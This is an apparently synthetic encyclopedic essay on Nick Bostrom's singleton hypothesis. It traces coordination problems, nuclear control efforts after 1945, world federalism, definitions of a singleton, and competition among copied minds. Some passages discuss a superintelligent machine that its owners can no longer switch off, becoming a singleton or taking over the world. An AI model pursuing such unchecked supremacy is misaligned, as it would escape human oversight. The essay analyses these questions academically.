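# Bostrom's singleton hypothesis as an answer to technology that cannot be controlled

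## Why dangerous technology raised the question of a single world authority

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a note written in 2005 and published in 2006, he held that Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not end up in such an order, a claim he called the singleton hypothesis. The most familiar candidate is a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* defines as all humankind united under one common political authority. Arguably none has existed so far.

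The hypothesis is a forecast, but it developed alongside a practical worry that some technologies may be so destructive and so easy to copy that separate governments cannot control them. Physicists and politicians debated this in 1945 over the atomic bomb, and the debate resumed around 2000 over genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology.

### Why neither side disarms alone

Both rounds of the argument depend on what social scientists call a coordination problem, in which each party, acting on its own incentives, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. The standard example is an arms race between two states. The table below ranks each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's number first in each pair.

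| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B disarms, A gets 3 by disarming too and 4 by arming, because an armed state can dictate terms to an unarmed one. If B arms, A gets 1 by staying unarmed and 2 by arming. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the table is symmetrical. Both states arm and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both disarmed. A treaty alone does not help, because signing it does not change these numbers and each side still gains by cheating.

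An outside body could change this choice by penalising states that arm. Suppose the numbers are amounts and not just rankings, and the body takes an amount *p* from any state that arms. Arming against an unarmed neighbour now brings 4 − *p*, compared with 3 for disarming. Arming against an armed neighbour brings 2 − *p*, compared with 1. If *p* is larger than 1, disarming is the better choice whatever the other side does. The hard part is political, since the outside body has to find out who is arming and be strong enough to punish the stronger of the two states.

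The table simplifies a good deal. Real governments choose repeatedly, they can spy on each other, and a state that can re-arm quickly has less to fear from disarming first. When many states are involved, each is also tempted to leave the work to others. The historian Campbell Craig, in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), describes how countries that would all gain from solving a shared problem each wait for another to pay for it, so nobody does. In his account, the remedy is an authority that can organise a common solution and spread the costs fairly.

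### What looked different around 2000

Governments could monitor the making of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and for decades only states could run the plants that produce them. Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that the next dangerous technologies would be harder to monitor. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. People with the right knowledge could use them, so individuals and small groups could do damage on a scale that had once taken a government. The products might also copy themselves, so that one release could grow without further effort by the person responsible. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

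Joy also noted that government laboratories had developed nuclear weapons largely in secret, while competing companies were developing the new technologies for sale. The dangerous uses of these technologies were hard to separate from the profitable ones.

Dangerous knowledge can become public without anyone stealing it or intending harm. Researchers in Australia were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, as a form of pest control, when they accidentally created a modified mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open scientific literature. Bostrom (2002) recounts the episode in *Existential Risks* because some suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

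Bostrom's early examples mostly concern molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects with atomic precision. A general-purpose machine called an assembler would build them from a design, using feedstock chemicals and energy. The most frightening product would be a bacterium-sized robot that feeds on organic matter, copies itself and could eventually consume the living world.

In his paper, Bostrom named dangers of this size "existential risks", meaning risks that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect (one person, a local population, or everyone) and whether the victims can recover. Genocide is local and terminal. A Nazi-style global empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.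 An existential risk is both global and terminal. Because the definition includes lost potential, it also covers disasters that people survive, such as a stable and repressive world government. This possibility is a concern for every proposal to address existential risks through a single authority.

Bostrom counted the first atomic test, in July 1945, as the earliest man-made existential risk, because some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later ruled this out, but the scientists had to decide with what they knew at the time, and Bostrom argued that this subjective kind of risk should guide decisions. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an eventual existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. A reader who thinks that figure is far too high can still accept his point about method. Societies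 have learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and even wars by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to learn from it.

### Joy's proposal to give the technologies up

Joy considered several ways to escape the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who went. Defensive shields seemed no better. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous, had suggested protecting the biosphere with nanomachines that would act as an immune system. Joy replied that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He settled on relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a technology because it is too dangerous. He was ready to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as the building of devices.

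As a precedent, Joy cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions, which was followed by international conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). He wanted inspections for the new technologies broadly like those for such weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering commercial laboratories and computer networks. He admitted that this would cut into privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

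The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered that October in *Promise and Peril*. He held that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment (Kurzweil, 2000).

Inevitable is a strong word, but the table shows what lies behind it. Giving up a technology protects people only if everyone gives it up, and the one who holds out may gain an advantage over all the rest. Joy's precedent does not really meet this difficulty. By his own account, the United States dropped biological weapons because they would be hard to invent and easy to copy, so that an American programme would mainly have armed America's enemies. A country in that position is better off without the weapon whatever others do. It was never in the situation of the table, where holding back alone is the worst outcome. Nanotechnology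 and genetic engineering promised cures, cheap goods and military strength to whoever went ahead, which puts them much closer to the table. Joy saw the danger of an arms race and thought that people could escape it if they could agree, as a species, on what they wanted. He wrote at some length about inspection, but he named no body that would deal with a country or a company that refused. (Bostrom raised the same doubt about bans in 2002.)

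### The older answer, after Hiroshima

People had looked for such an authority before. On 15 November 1945, three months after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons. The Lord Chancellor read their statement to the House of Lords that day, according to Hansard (*HL Deb 15 November 1945*).

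The philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke in the same chamber two weeks later, and one sentence of his speech, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 28 November 1945*, gives the reasoning behind the payoff table. Russell saw no use in "paper prohibitions" on making or using the bomb, because nobody could enforce them and a state seriously considering war would suffer a higher penalty for obeying than for disobeying. He was equally doubtful about giving the bomb to the United Nations as it then stood, because whoever held it would have to be strong enough to fight a great power. He wanted an international body with that strength and sole control of atomic energy. Once it existed, he expected the arrangement to sustain itself as habits of political action grew up around it. It was much less clear how to create such a body. Russell put his hopes in frank talks with the Soviet Union, and thought the machinery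 would be easy to build once the will was present.

Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, wanted to place the bomb with "trustees for humanity", who might be the members of the Security Council, voting without a veto. If the United Nations would not take on the job, he preferred that the United States keep the stock. So within an hour the House had heard suggestions for two possible single holders, an international body and a dominant state.

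*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how diplomats tried something along Russell's lines. In March 1946 a group of American consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drew up the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. They judged that inspection alone would not be enough. Under their plan, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and all other plants with military uses, and would license the harmless ones. The authority's plants would be spread across many countries, so that no country would be left far ahead if the authority collapsed. The plan called for a monopoly over one technology, well short of a world government, and its designers did not count on it lasting.

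Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made the American delegate, took a changed version to the United Nations in June 1946, telling delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no great power able to veto it, and a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities as the first step. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. His plan left each state to punish offenders under its own laws and kept the veto. Each man wanted the other side to move first, the Soviet Union by exposing itself and the United States by disarming, and in the table the side that moves first risks ending up with a 1. That December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed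 it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the talks would have failed under almost any handling. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and were in no great hurry to give it up. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty the others would be free to respond anyway, even with war. This bears directly on Russell's point, since abolishing the veto would not have changed the balance of force.

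World federalists, a popular movement, wanted much more. They sought a democratic world government with limited powers, modeled on the American states' exchange of a loose confederation for a federal constitution in 1787. The distinction mattered to them because, as the historian Joseph Baratta explains in *The Politics of World Federation*, a confederation like the United Nations can give orders only to governments and can compel them only by force. A federation makes law for individuals, so courts and police can deal with an offender while the member states carry on beneath it. In 1949, 111 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy, sponsored a resolution that would have made developing the United Nations into a world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. The largest American federalist group peaked that year at 47,000 members, and the worldwide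 movement had 151,000 members in 1950.

Albert Einstein was the best-known supporter of world government. In a 1947 *Atlantic* passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he said that world government was certain to come in time and that the open question was what people would have to sacrifice for it. He would not have let any member secede, and he accepted that this risked civil war. If another world war came first, he expected the victor to set up the world government.

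The federalists never agreed on what kind of world government they wanted. Some wanted to admit only democracies, while others wanted to include every state. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn devised a world assembly with 30 votes each for the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India, 16 for countries such as Britain and France, and fewer for smaller countries, down to one for the smallest. Clark wanted the government to have only the powers it needed to keep the peace. The writer G. A. Borgese objected that a government with no task except security would be a world police state, and wanted it to have taxes, a currency and control over migration. Baratta regards the transition to world government as the greatest problem. Federalists rejected conquest, so they needed the consent of the governments whose power they meant to reduce, and after 1947 the two most important, the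 United States and the Soviet Union, were enemies.

Craig dates the decline of the idea of world government from the failure of Baruch's plan, since no state would trust such a government while other states had, or might soon have, atomic bombs. That date fits the diplomacy better than the movement for world government, which was at its largest more than two years later. But by the 1950s, serious talk of world government had largely ended. Around 1960 two prominent American theorists of power politics, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how to create one. According to Craig, Russell at one point proposed doing so by waging war on the Soviet Union, though he had proposed nothing of the kind in the House of Lords in 1945.

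### The texts

Bostrom worked on the idea of a single top-level authority, and on the dangers it might answer, over some twenty years. The main texts are these:

- 1998: a message to an internet mailing list.
- 2001–2002: papers on existential risk, chiefly *Existential Risks*, with a first version in 2001 and publication in 2002. Its appendix uses the word singleton.
- 2004: "The Future of Human Evolution", a book chapter on competition and the loss of what people value.
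- 2006: "What is a Singleton?", the note that states the hypothesis.
- 2014: *Superintelligence*, a book on machines that far outperform the best human minds.
- 2019: "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", an article on preventive policing and global governance.

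## What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it for a single top-level agency with two powers. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

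An agency must have both powers to count as a singleton. A fleet of hidden nuclear submarines might deter every attacker, but it could not collect taxes in Brazil or move a border. Roman emperors taxed and divided up land from Britain to Egypt, but their own generals kept overthrowing them, and Persia stayed outside their control. Because the condition on threats includes threats to an agency's supremacy, an agency that could survive anything but could not stop a rival from growing as strong as itself would not qualify.

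A singleton may leave these abilities unused. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice, because it would only guarantee security or carry out a few other minimal tasks. It would still be a singleton if it never levied a tax, as long as it could. Any number of people and groups with conflicting aims may exist below the top level, as in a liberal democracy. Bostrom warns against picturing every singleton as a huge, rigid, unimaginative and meddling bureaucracy, though some would be.

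### Which threats, and for how long

If the ability to prevent any threat is taken literally, no agency could have it. Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, and a universal inevitable threat as one that would do this to every possible agency. The most plausible example is the end of the universe. In a heat death, the universe reaches maximum entropy and information processing becomes impossible, so nothing could make decisions. If even one universal inevitable threat exists, no agency can prevent all threats, and nothing will ever be a singleton.

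The objection is correct about the wording, but the definition is easy to repair if it counts only threats from other agents, such as rebels, rival states or competing machines. Bostrom's arguments are about such rivals and do not require a singleton to survive the death of the stars.

Bostrom's definition does not require a singleton to prevent threats permanently, although later summaries sometimes add this condition. Near the end of the 2006 note, he wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies could stop internal challenges from arising. The stronger reading is common enough that people have argued against it. In the online discussion of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay about the goals of intelligent machines, one participant complained that the term assumes an eternal and unchanging agent, and proposed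 a weaker concept, the "Lonelyton". It keeps the single top-level agency and its effective control but has no condition about threats or duration. Rome, the Aztec Empire, Calvin's Geneva and the British Empire did not last, but all were Lonelytons relative to some smaller world.

This drops much more than permanence. The British Empire never governed France or Russia, so it was alone at the top only if "the world" means the places it ruled, and every government is alone at the top in that sense. It would be enough to require that the agency be able to defeat any rival that exists or is in prospect at the time, without specifying how long it must last. An order that met this condition for a century and then broke up would have been a singleton for that century. It would also have made the singleton hypothesis true, strictly speaking, although it might have determined very little about the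 long-term future.

### How far the world extends

By "world" Bostrom means everything within causal reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. It could therefore be a singleton one year and not the next, with its laws and its army unchanged, because settlers on Mars had won their independence. (A dozen scientists on the Moon whom Earth could overrule at will would hardly be independent, so they would not matter.)

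Loyal colonists would remain part of the singleton, but nobody on Earth could police them if an order took thousands of years to arrive. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require their descendants to share that desire. Checks for this desire would become stricter as technology improved, so the probability of defection would approach zero.

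A singleton's checks against defection have to improve quickly as well as indefinitely. Suppose the chance of a defection is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. This chance approaches zero, but so does the chance that nobody has defected after *n* generations, which is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, or 1/(*n* + 1). If the chance of a defection falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that the singleton is still whole never drops below one half.

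### How the wording changed

Bostrom used the word for years before he settled on a definition. In November 1998, he told an internet mailing list that he was "still looking for a really good definition" (Bostrom 1998, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*). He said that a singleton need not have a single mind, and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency. The economist Robin Hanson had described a race to colonize space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are competing for. Bostrom thought this incompatible with a singleton because it would be globally wasteful. He left open what a singleton would be efficient at, but said one goal it might adopt was to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion.

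In 1998, Bostrom identified a singleton mainly by its results. By the time he wrote the appendix to his paper on existential risks, he was describing a structure with "only one independent agent" at the highest level of organization. In the 2004 chapter, which he later revised, he described one independent decision-making power, which may or may not be a world government. In the 2006 note, he called it an "agency" instead and set out its two powers.

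His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, moved back towards defining a singleton by results. It describes one as some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems, and its examples include a democracy, a tyranny and an alien overlord. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, more briefly calls a singleton internally coordinated and without opponents. Having no opponents is a matter of structure, while internal coordination is closer to a result, and an agency could have one without the other.

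### Governments, machines and hegemons

A democratic world republic would count as a singleton if it had enough force to defeat a rebellious member. Einstein's version, which gave members no right to secede, at least aimed at this. A federation whose members kept their own nuclear weapons would not count. Holding elections would not disqualify a republic, because the republic goes on making decisions when the people in office change.

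The condition on internal threats is the difficult one for a world dictatorship to meet, since dictators often fall to their own generals. Whether it is met depends largely on whether the agency is taken to be the dictator or the regime. If a general can seize power and keep governing through the same party, army and police, the regime may be a singleton even though no particular dictator is safe. The regime is not a singleton if a coup could split the army and leave two states.

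Bostrom counts a friendly superintelligent machine as a singleton, assuming that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A machine that its owners can still switch off therefore does not qualify, however intelligent it is. He would also count a "transcending upload", a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, if it achieved world domination. Friendliness is not part of the definition. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues note in *Singleton*, a LessWrong wiki entry, that a singleton might obliterate civilization on coming to power.

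Today's United Nations has neither power. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself, several members could defeat any force the organization might assemble, and its money comes from governments that it cannot compel to pay. Bostrom calls the United Nations and the League of Nations the two most ambitious efforts so far to set up a limited form of world government. The Covid-19 pandemic showed some of the United Nations' limits, since it could not overrule national governments as a singleton could have. Countries hoarded protective equipment and tests, closed borders counterproductively and were not open with important data, as Jebari and Adler (2025) describe in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*.

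A hegemonic state that faces nuclear rivals is not a singleton either, however rich it is, because a rival could destroy it. The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, are a harder case. Walker argues in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's 2014 book, that "quintessentially human considerations" kept the United States from using its advantage to create a singleton, which assumes that it could have. In an online reading group on the book, led by KatjaGrace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Whoever is right, the United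 States had at most an opportunity to become a singleton in 1946. It did not control Soviet taxes or territory, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

Some writers on security use "singleton" more loosely than Bostrom does. Zweibelson (2023) imagines a catastrophic war between people who have a working AI singleton and people trying to develop one. By Bostrom's definition, a power that could lose such a war is not yet a singleton.

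### Can a moral code be an agency?

Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Each follower gives up 2 units of benefit and would receive favours worth 5 if everybody else followed the code. When a share *x* of the population follows it, a follower's net gain is 5*x* − 2, so outsiders have a reason to join once *x* is above 40%.

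Some people may only pretend to follow the code. If followers detect half of the pretenders and refuse them favours, pretenders gain 2.5*x* on average and give up nothing, so honest membership is better only when *x* is above 80%. If followers detect fewer than 40% of the pretenders, honest membership is never better. Bostrom accordingly says the code's success depends on whether monitoring and enforcement are feasible. He counts the result as a singleton if everyone adopts the code and it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society.

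Bostrom also says that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense.

It is hard to see who decides anything in either case. Sooner or later somebody will invent something that the code does not cover, and the code's followers may then disagree about what it implies, as Christians did at the Reformation. But people do treat a group as an agent when its behaviour is coherent enough, whatever goes on inside it. According to the entry on singletons that Pablo created for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, humanity would only have to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. A large company fits that description even though thousands of people with different aims work for it.

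A company has a board to make decisions, and Bostrom seems to require something similar of a singleton. He writes in the 2004 chapter that a singleton need not be a monolith, except in the trivial sense of having "some kind of mechanism or decision procedure" for solving its internal coordination problems. A list of precepts alone cannot meet this standard, but a moral code can if it includes a procedure its followers accept for settling disputes and new cases, such as a court or a voting rule.

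Convergence on the same values is a weaker candidate, because by itself it supplies neither of the two powers a singleton needs, though it would make a singleton much easier to set up. People who all value their own survival most have the same values but may still have good reason to fight. Impartial values would help a great deal, because two states that both ranked mutual disarmament first would no longer be tempted to cheat each other. They could still disagree about the facts, such as whether a new technology is dangerous, and they would need a way to deal with the first newcomer who did not share their values.

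### Singleton and world government

Bostrom treats a world government in the ordinary sense as only one of many types of singleton. Strictly, a world government would not be a singleton if it had independent colonies within reach or was too weak to hold its members.

The usual definitions in political science also include requirements that Bostrom leaves out. Jebari and Adler report that the theorist Alexander Wendt thinks of a world state as a global institution with a monopoly on organized violence that people consider legitimate. Bostrom doesn't require legitimacy, so a tyranny that everybody hated would be a singleton as long as nobody could overthrow it, but it would not be a world state in Wendt's sense.

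Jebari and Adler use a wider term, "world system of governance", for global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, resolve conflicts with an authority that states accept, and make cooperation much easier. The term covers both a centralized world state and a voluntary union of sovereign states, which would not be a singleton if its members were free to leave. A proposal between these two, by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, would place nuclear weapons under control systems that require several separate authorities to agree, without merging the world into one state. This arrangement would not be a singleton if a great power could pull out and rearm, but it probably would be if the joint decisions bound even the strongest members, just as the United States is one state despite its separation of powers.

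The LessWrong essay *Singleton* treats "singleton" and "world government" as equivalent. When a reader pointed out that Bostrom's concept was much broader, the reply was that world government was the main version relevant in the short term. Another reader wondered about a "non-sovereign singleton", which might control only existential risks while countries ran their other affairs and perhaps even fought wars. This reader noted that the medieval Church took about a tenth of peasants' incomes while European states were often at war. A body can therefore collect taxes without being supreme. A body limited to existential risks would be a singleton only if it could stop a country that was losing a war from using a forbidden weapon, and that much power would make it effectively sovereign.

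### Is it true by definition that only a singleton will do?

A commenter on the same essay asked why a world government would be any good at preventing disasters, and wrote that scaling up is "not a reduction to a solved problem". The commenter argued that present governments struggle with predictable weather and with earthquakes along known fault lines, and that conflicts between states might become conflicts between interest groups inside one state.

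Bostrom could answer that a world government which failed in this way would not be a singleton, since he wrote in 2006 that all possible singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. But this makes it true by definition that only a singleton can solve such problems. If two hundred sovereign states ended every arms race by treaty, they would count as a singleton, and the claim would still be true. Under this definition, the singleton hypothesis is only the forecast that humanity will somehow learn to solve its coordination problems. Read this way, neither the claim nor the hypothesis gives anyone a reason to prefer a powerful central authority to a set of treaties, but a reader who accepts them could easily come away thinking that they do.

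The best reply is to define a singleton by its structure, as one agency at the top with the two powers, and to treat its ability to solve coordination problems as a claim that needs an argument. In the 2004 chapter, Bostrom argues that a country protecting valued but unproductive activities will fall behind countries that do not, whereas a singleton can protect them without being overtaken because it has no outside competitors. This argument could be wrong, for example if separate countries could reliably bind one another by treaty. It also depends on Bostrom's stated assumption that the singleton's decision mechanism is integrated enough to solve its internal coordination problems. The commenter's doubt about world government applies to this assumption.

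This reading fits most of what Bostrom wrote. In 2006 he said only that certain coordination problems "may be unsolvable" with many independent agencies at the top level. According to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, one aim of policy should be the ability to establish a singleton, a regime of intensive global surveillance, or a way to suppress dangerous information thoroughly, if coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically. Listing these as alternatives would be odd if anything that worked were automatically a singleton. States have also solved some global problems without one. The LessWrong discussion mentions the agreements that cut ozone-damaging CFCs. So a singleton is not always needed to solve global coordination problems, and the case for one has to be made for particular problems.

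Diego Caleiro, a participant in the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, suggested a singleton that could only hold evolutionary competition in check. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and he was not sure what it would mean. His doubt seems reasonable, because to hold back competitors who are more productive than everyone else, the agency would have to tax or restrain them against their will, and it would then need most of the powers in Bostrom's definition.

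## The first argument: competition could remove what people value

Bostrom's first published case for a singleton was about evolution. He feared that free competition among future minds could slowly eliminate consciousness, leisure and most other things people care about, even if nobody attacked anyone. He circulated a draft in May 2001, outlined the argument in eleven steps in the appendix to his 2002 paper on existential risks, and published it in full in 2004 as "The Future of Human Evolution". The 2002 paper classed this kind of disaster as a "whimper", in which an advanced civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses what people value.

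Bostrom thought the path from bacteria to people was weaker evidence than it seems that evolution tends toward progress. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would still be living on one of the others, looking back on an unbroken history of progress. Even if that progress was no accident, it might not continue.

### Minds that can be copied

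Humans evolve slowly because they reproduce slowly. A generation takes at least fifteen years, and most couples have far fewer children than they could support. Uploaded minds could reproduce much faster because their copies would be adults as soon as they started running. A population of uploads or artificial minds could double in days. These minds might also predict which traits would succeed and edit themselves to match before competitors displaced them.

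Fast copying would also end the prosperity that lets people be inefficient. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and no economy could keep up with uploads that copied themselves freely. A government that promised each copy a minimum income would soon be bankrupt. Settling space would not help for long. Even colonists spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional only to the square of the time elapsed, while unchecked copying is exponential. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that exponential reproduction cannot last because every individual takes up space. Eventually most minds would live near subsistence, where a small waste of resources could be fatal.

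### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom describes two ways in which such a population might lose what matters. In one, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. A competitive upload stops doing its own arithmetic and rents time on a specialist module. It does the same with language, and eventually hires an executive module to read its goals and run its life. Modules built to a common standard work together better, which pushes everyone towards standard parts. An upload that keeps a whole human mind gradually loses ground to those that don't.

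The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to a world with great wealth and nobody to benefit from it, not to minds made of silicon. He admits that abilities might work best when combined in something like a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work, perhaps "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People enjoy jokes, games, dancing and friendship because those tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but a future economy might not reward any of those tastes.

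### Bans, taxes and rival states

Stopping the harmful types from arising would be hard. Copying errors are easy to prevent, since a computer can check each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change by learning, enhancing themselves and combining modules in new ways, and preventing all of that might require a static society without experiments. Some people alive today would also happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom could see no practical and ethical way of removing them from the population.

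Bostrom preferred to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their human qualities, so that outsourcing continued only where it brought the largest returns. It would not need to eliminate every mindless competitor, because useful machines could make everybody richer, much as people now benefit from other species.

In the terms of Bostrom's appendix, "hobbyists" are agents who spend some of their resources on enjoyment, and "maximizers" are agents who put everything into growth. If hobbyists start with 99% of the world's resources and grow by 2% a year, while maximizers start with 1% and grow by 3%, the ratio of maximizers' resources to hobbyists' rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year. Their shares become equal after ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) years, or about 470. A tax that takes a third of the maximizers' growth lowers their growth rate to 2%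 and stops the shift.

If one small state with a thousandth of the world's resources refuses to levy the tax and fills up with maximizers, its resources match those of the rest of the world combined in about 710 years. With minds that copy themselves, this happens much faster. In the last two rows of the table, the slower side doubles every three weeks and the faster side every two, so the ratio of their growth rates is still two to three.

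| Case | Slower side at the start | Faster side at the start | Shares equal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 99%, growing 2% a year | 1%, growing 3% a year | about 470 years |
| Tax everywhere | 99%, growing 2% a year | 1%, growing 2% a year | never |
| Tax everywhere except one state | 99.9%, growing 2% a year | 0.1%, growing 3% a year | about 710 years |
| Fast copying, no tax | 99%, doubling every 3 weeks | 1%, doubling every 2 weeks | about 40 weeks |
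| Fast copying, tax everywhere except one state | 99.9%, doubling every 3 weeks | 0.1%, doubling every 2 weeks | about 60 weeks |

In the fast-copying rows, total resources grow nearly 20,000-fold within the 40 weeks, which is possible only if there is an enormous amount of unused computing capacity. If that capacity ran out sooner, the shares would stop changing or the two sides would start fighting over the existing capacity.

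Bostrom's argument leads to a singleton because a state that taxes competitive activity to protect what people value could lose ground to a state that doesn't. A singleton has no outside competitors to overtake it. A country with competitors might drop its protections long before any of them caught up.

### Hanson's race to the stars

Bostrom linked this argument to the wasteful colonization race he had discussed in his 1998 message. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to work out how advanced civilizations would behave, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of them. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Most seeds die on the way, and whoever reaches an empty oasis first owns it.

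Suppose a colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds on a 50-light-year trip at half the speed of light. One seed in 100 survives, so the colony leaves ten successors. Each generation takes 200 years, and the frontier advances at a quarter of the speed of light. A more impatient colony launches only 200 seeds, but after 60 years. It leaves just two successors, but its descendants advance at almost a third of the speed of light and reach the empty oases first. Any group that leaves more than one successor per colony can accept fewer successors in exchange for more speed, and eventually some group will. At the front, each colony therefore ends up with exactly one surviving seed on average, however many it launches, because the losses in flight cancel out all the growth at the oases.

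Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. This is milder than the paper's title suggests, because his colonists leave behind whatever is too slow to exploit, perhaps including most starlight and much of the mass of stars. Colonists who stay to use it fall behind. People who prefer a slower pace could use these resources later, though Hanson acknowledged that he had hardly analysed later waves of colonists.

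The model also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, that colonies are independent, that their values vary or can change, that the race goes on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front, and that technology has stopped improving. A singleton could remove the first two conditions by allocating the stars in advance and holding colonists to the allocation. Regional agreements would do less. In a mailing-list discussion in March 1998, Hanson argued that a region would still fear falling behind its neighbours. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders and not in the interiors. Hanson doubted that this would last, but said that somebody would have to work out a model to be sure.

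The assumption that selection has enough time to act looks doubtful. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts this with long-range colonization, which has few generations and so may lead to different strategies. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has an end. A small handicap may never have time to matter. A fleet slower by one part in a billion would arrive only about ten years late after travelling ten billion light-years at nearly the speed of light.

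In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom had drawn a practical conclusion from the same idea in 2002. He thought a colonization race might be impossible to stop once it began, so the only feasible way to avoid losing what people value might be to prevent the race from starting.

### Do the valued traits really lose?

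The hobbyists in the table fall behind because they spend while the maximizers save. They could save too, and enjoy themselves later. If growth stops after 500 years, hobbyists who also grew at 3% until then still have their 99% share. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, calls this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, using Paul Christiano's term. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how they eventually use those resources.

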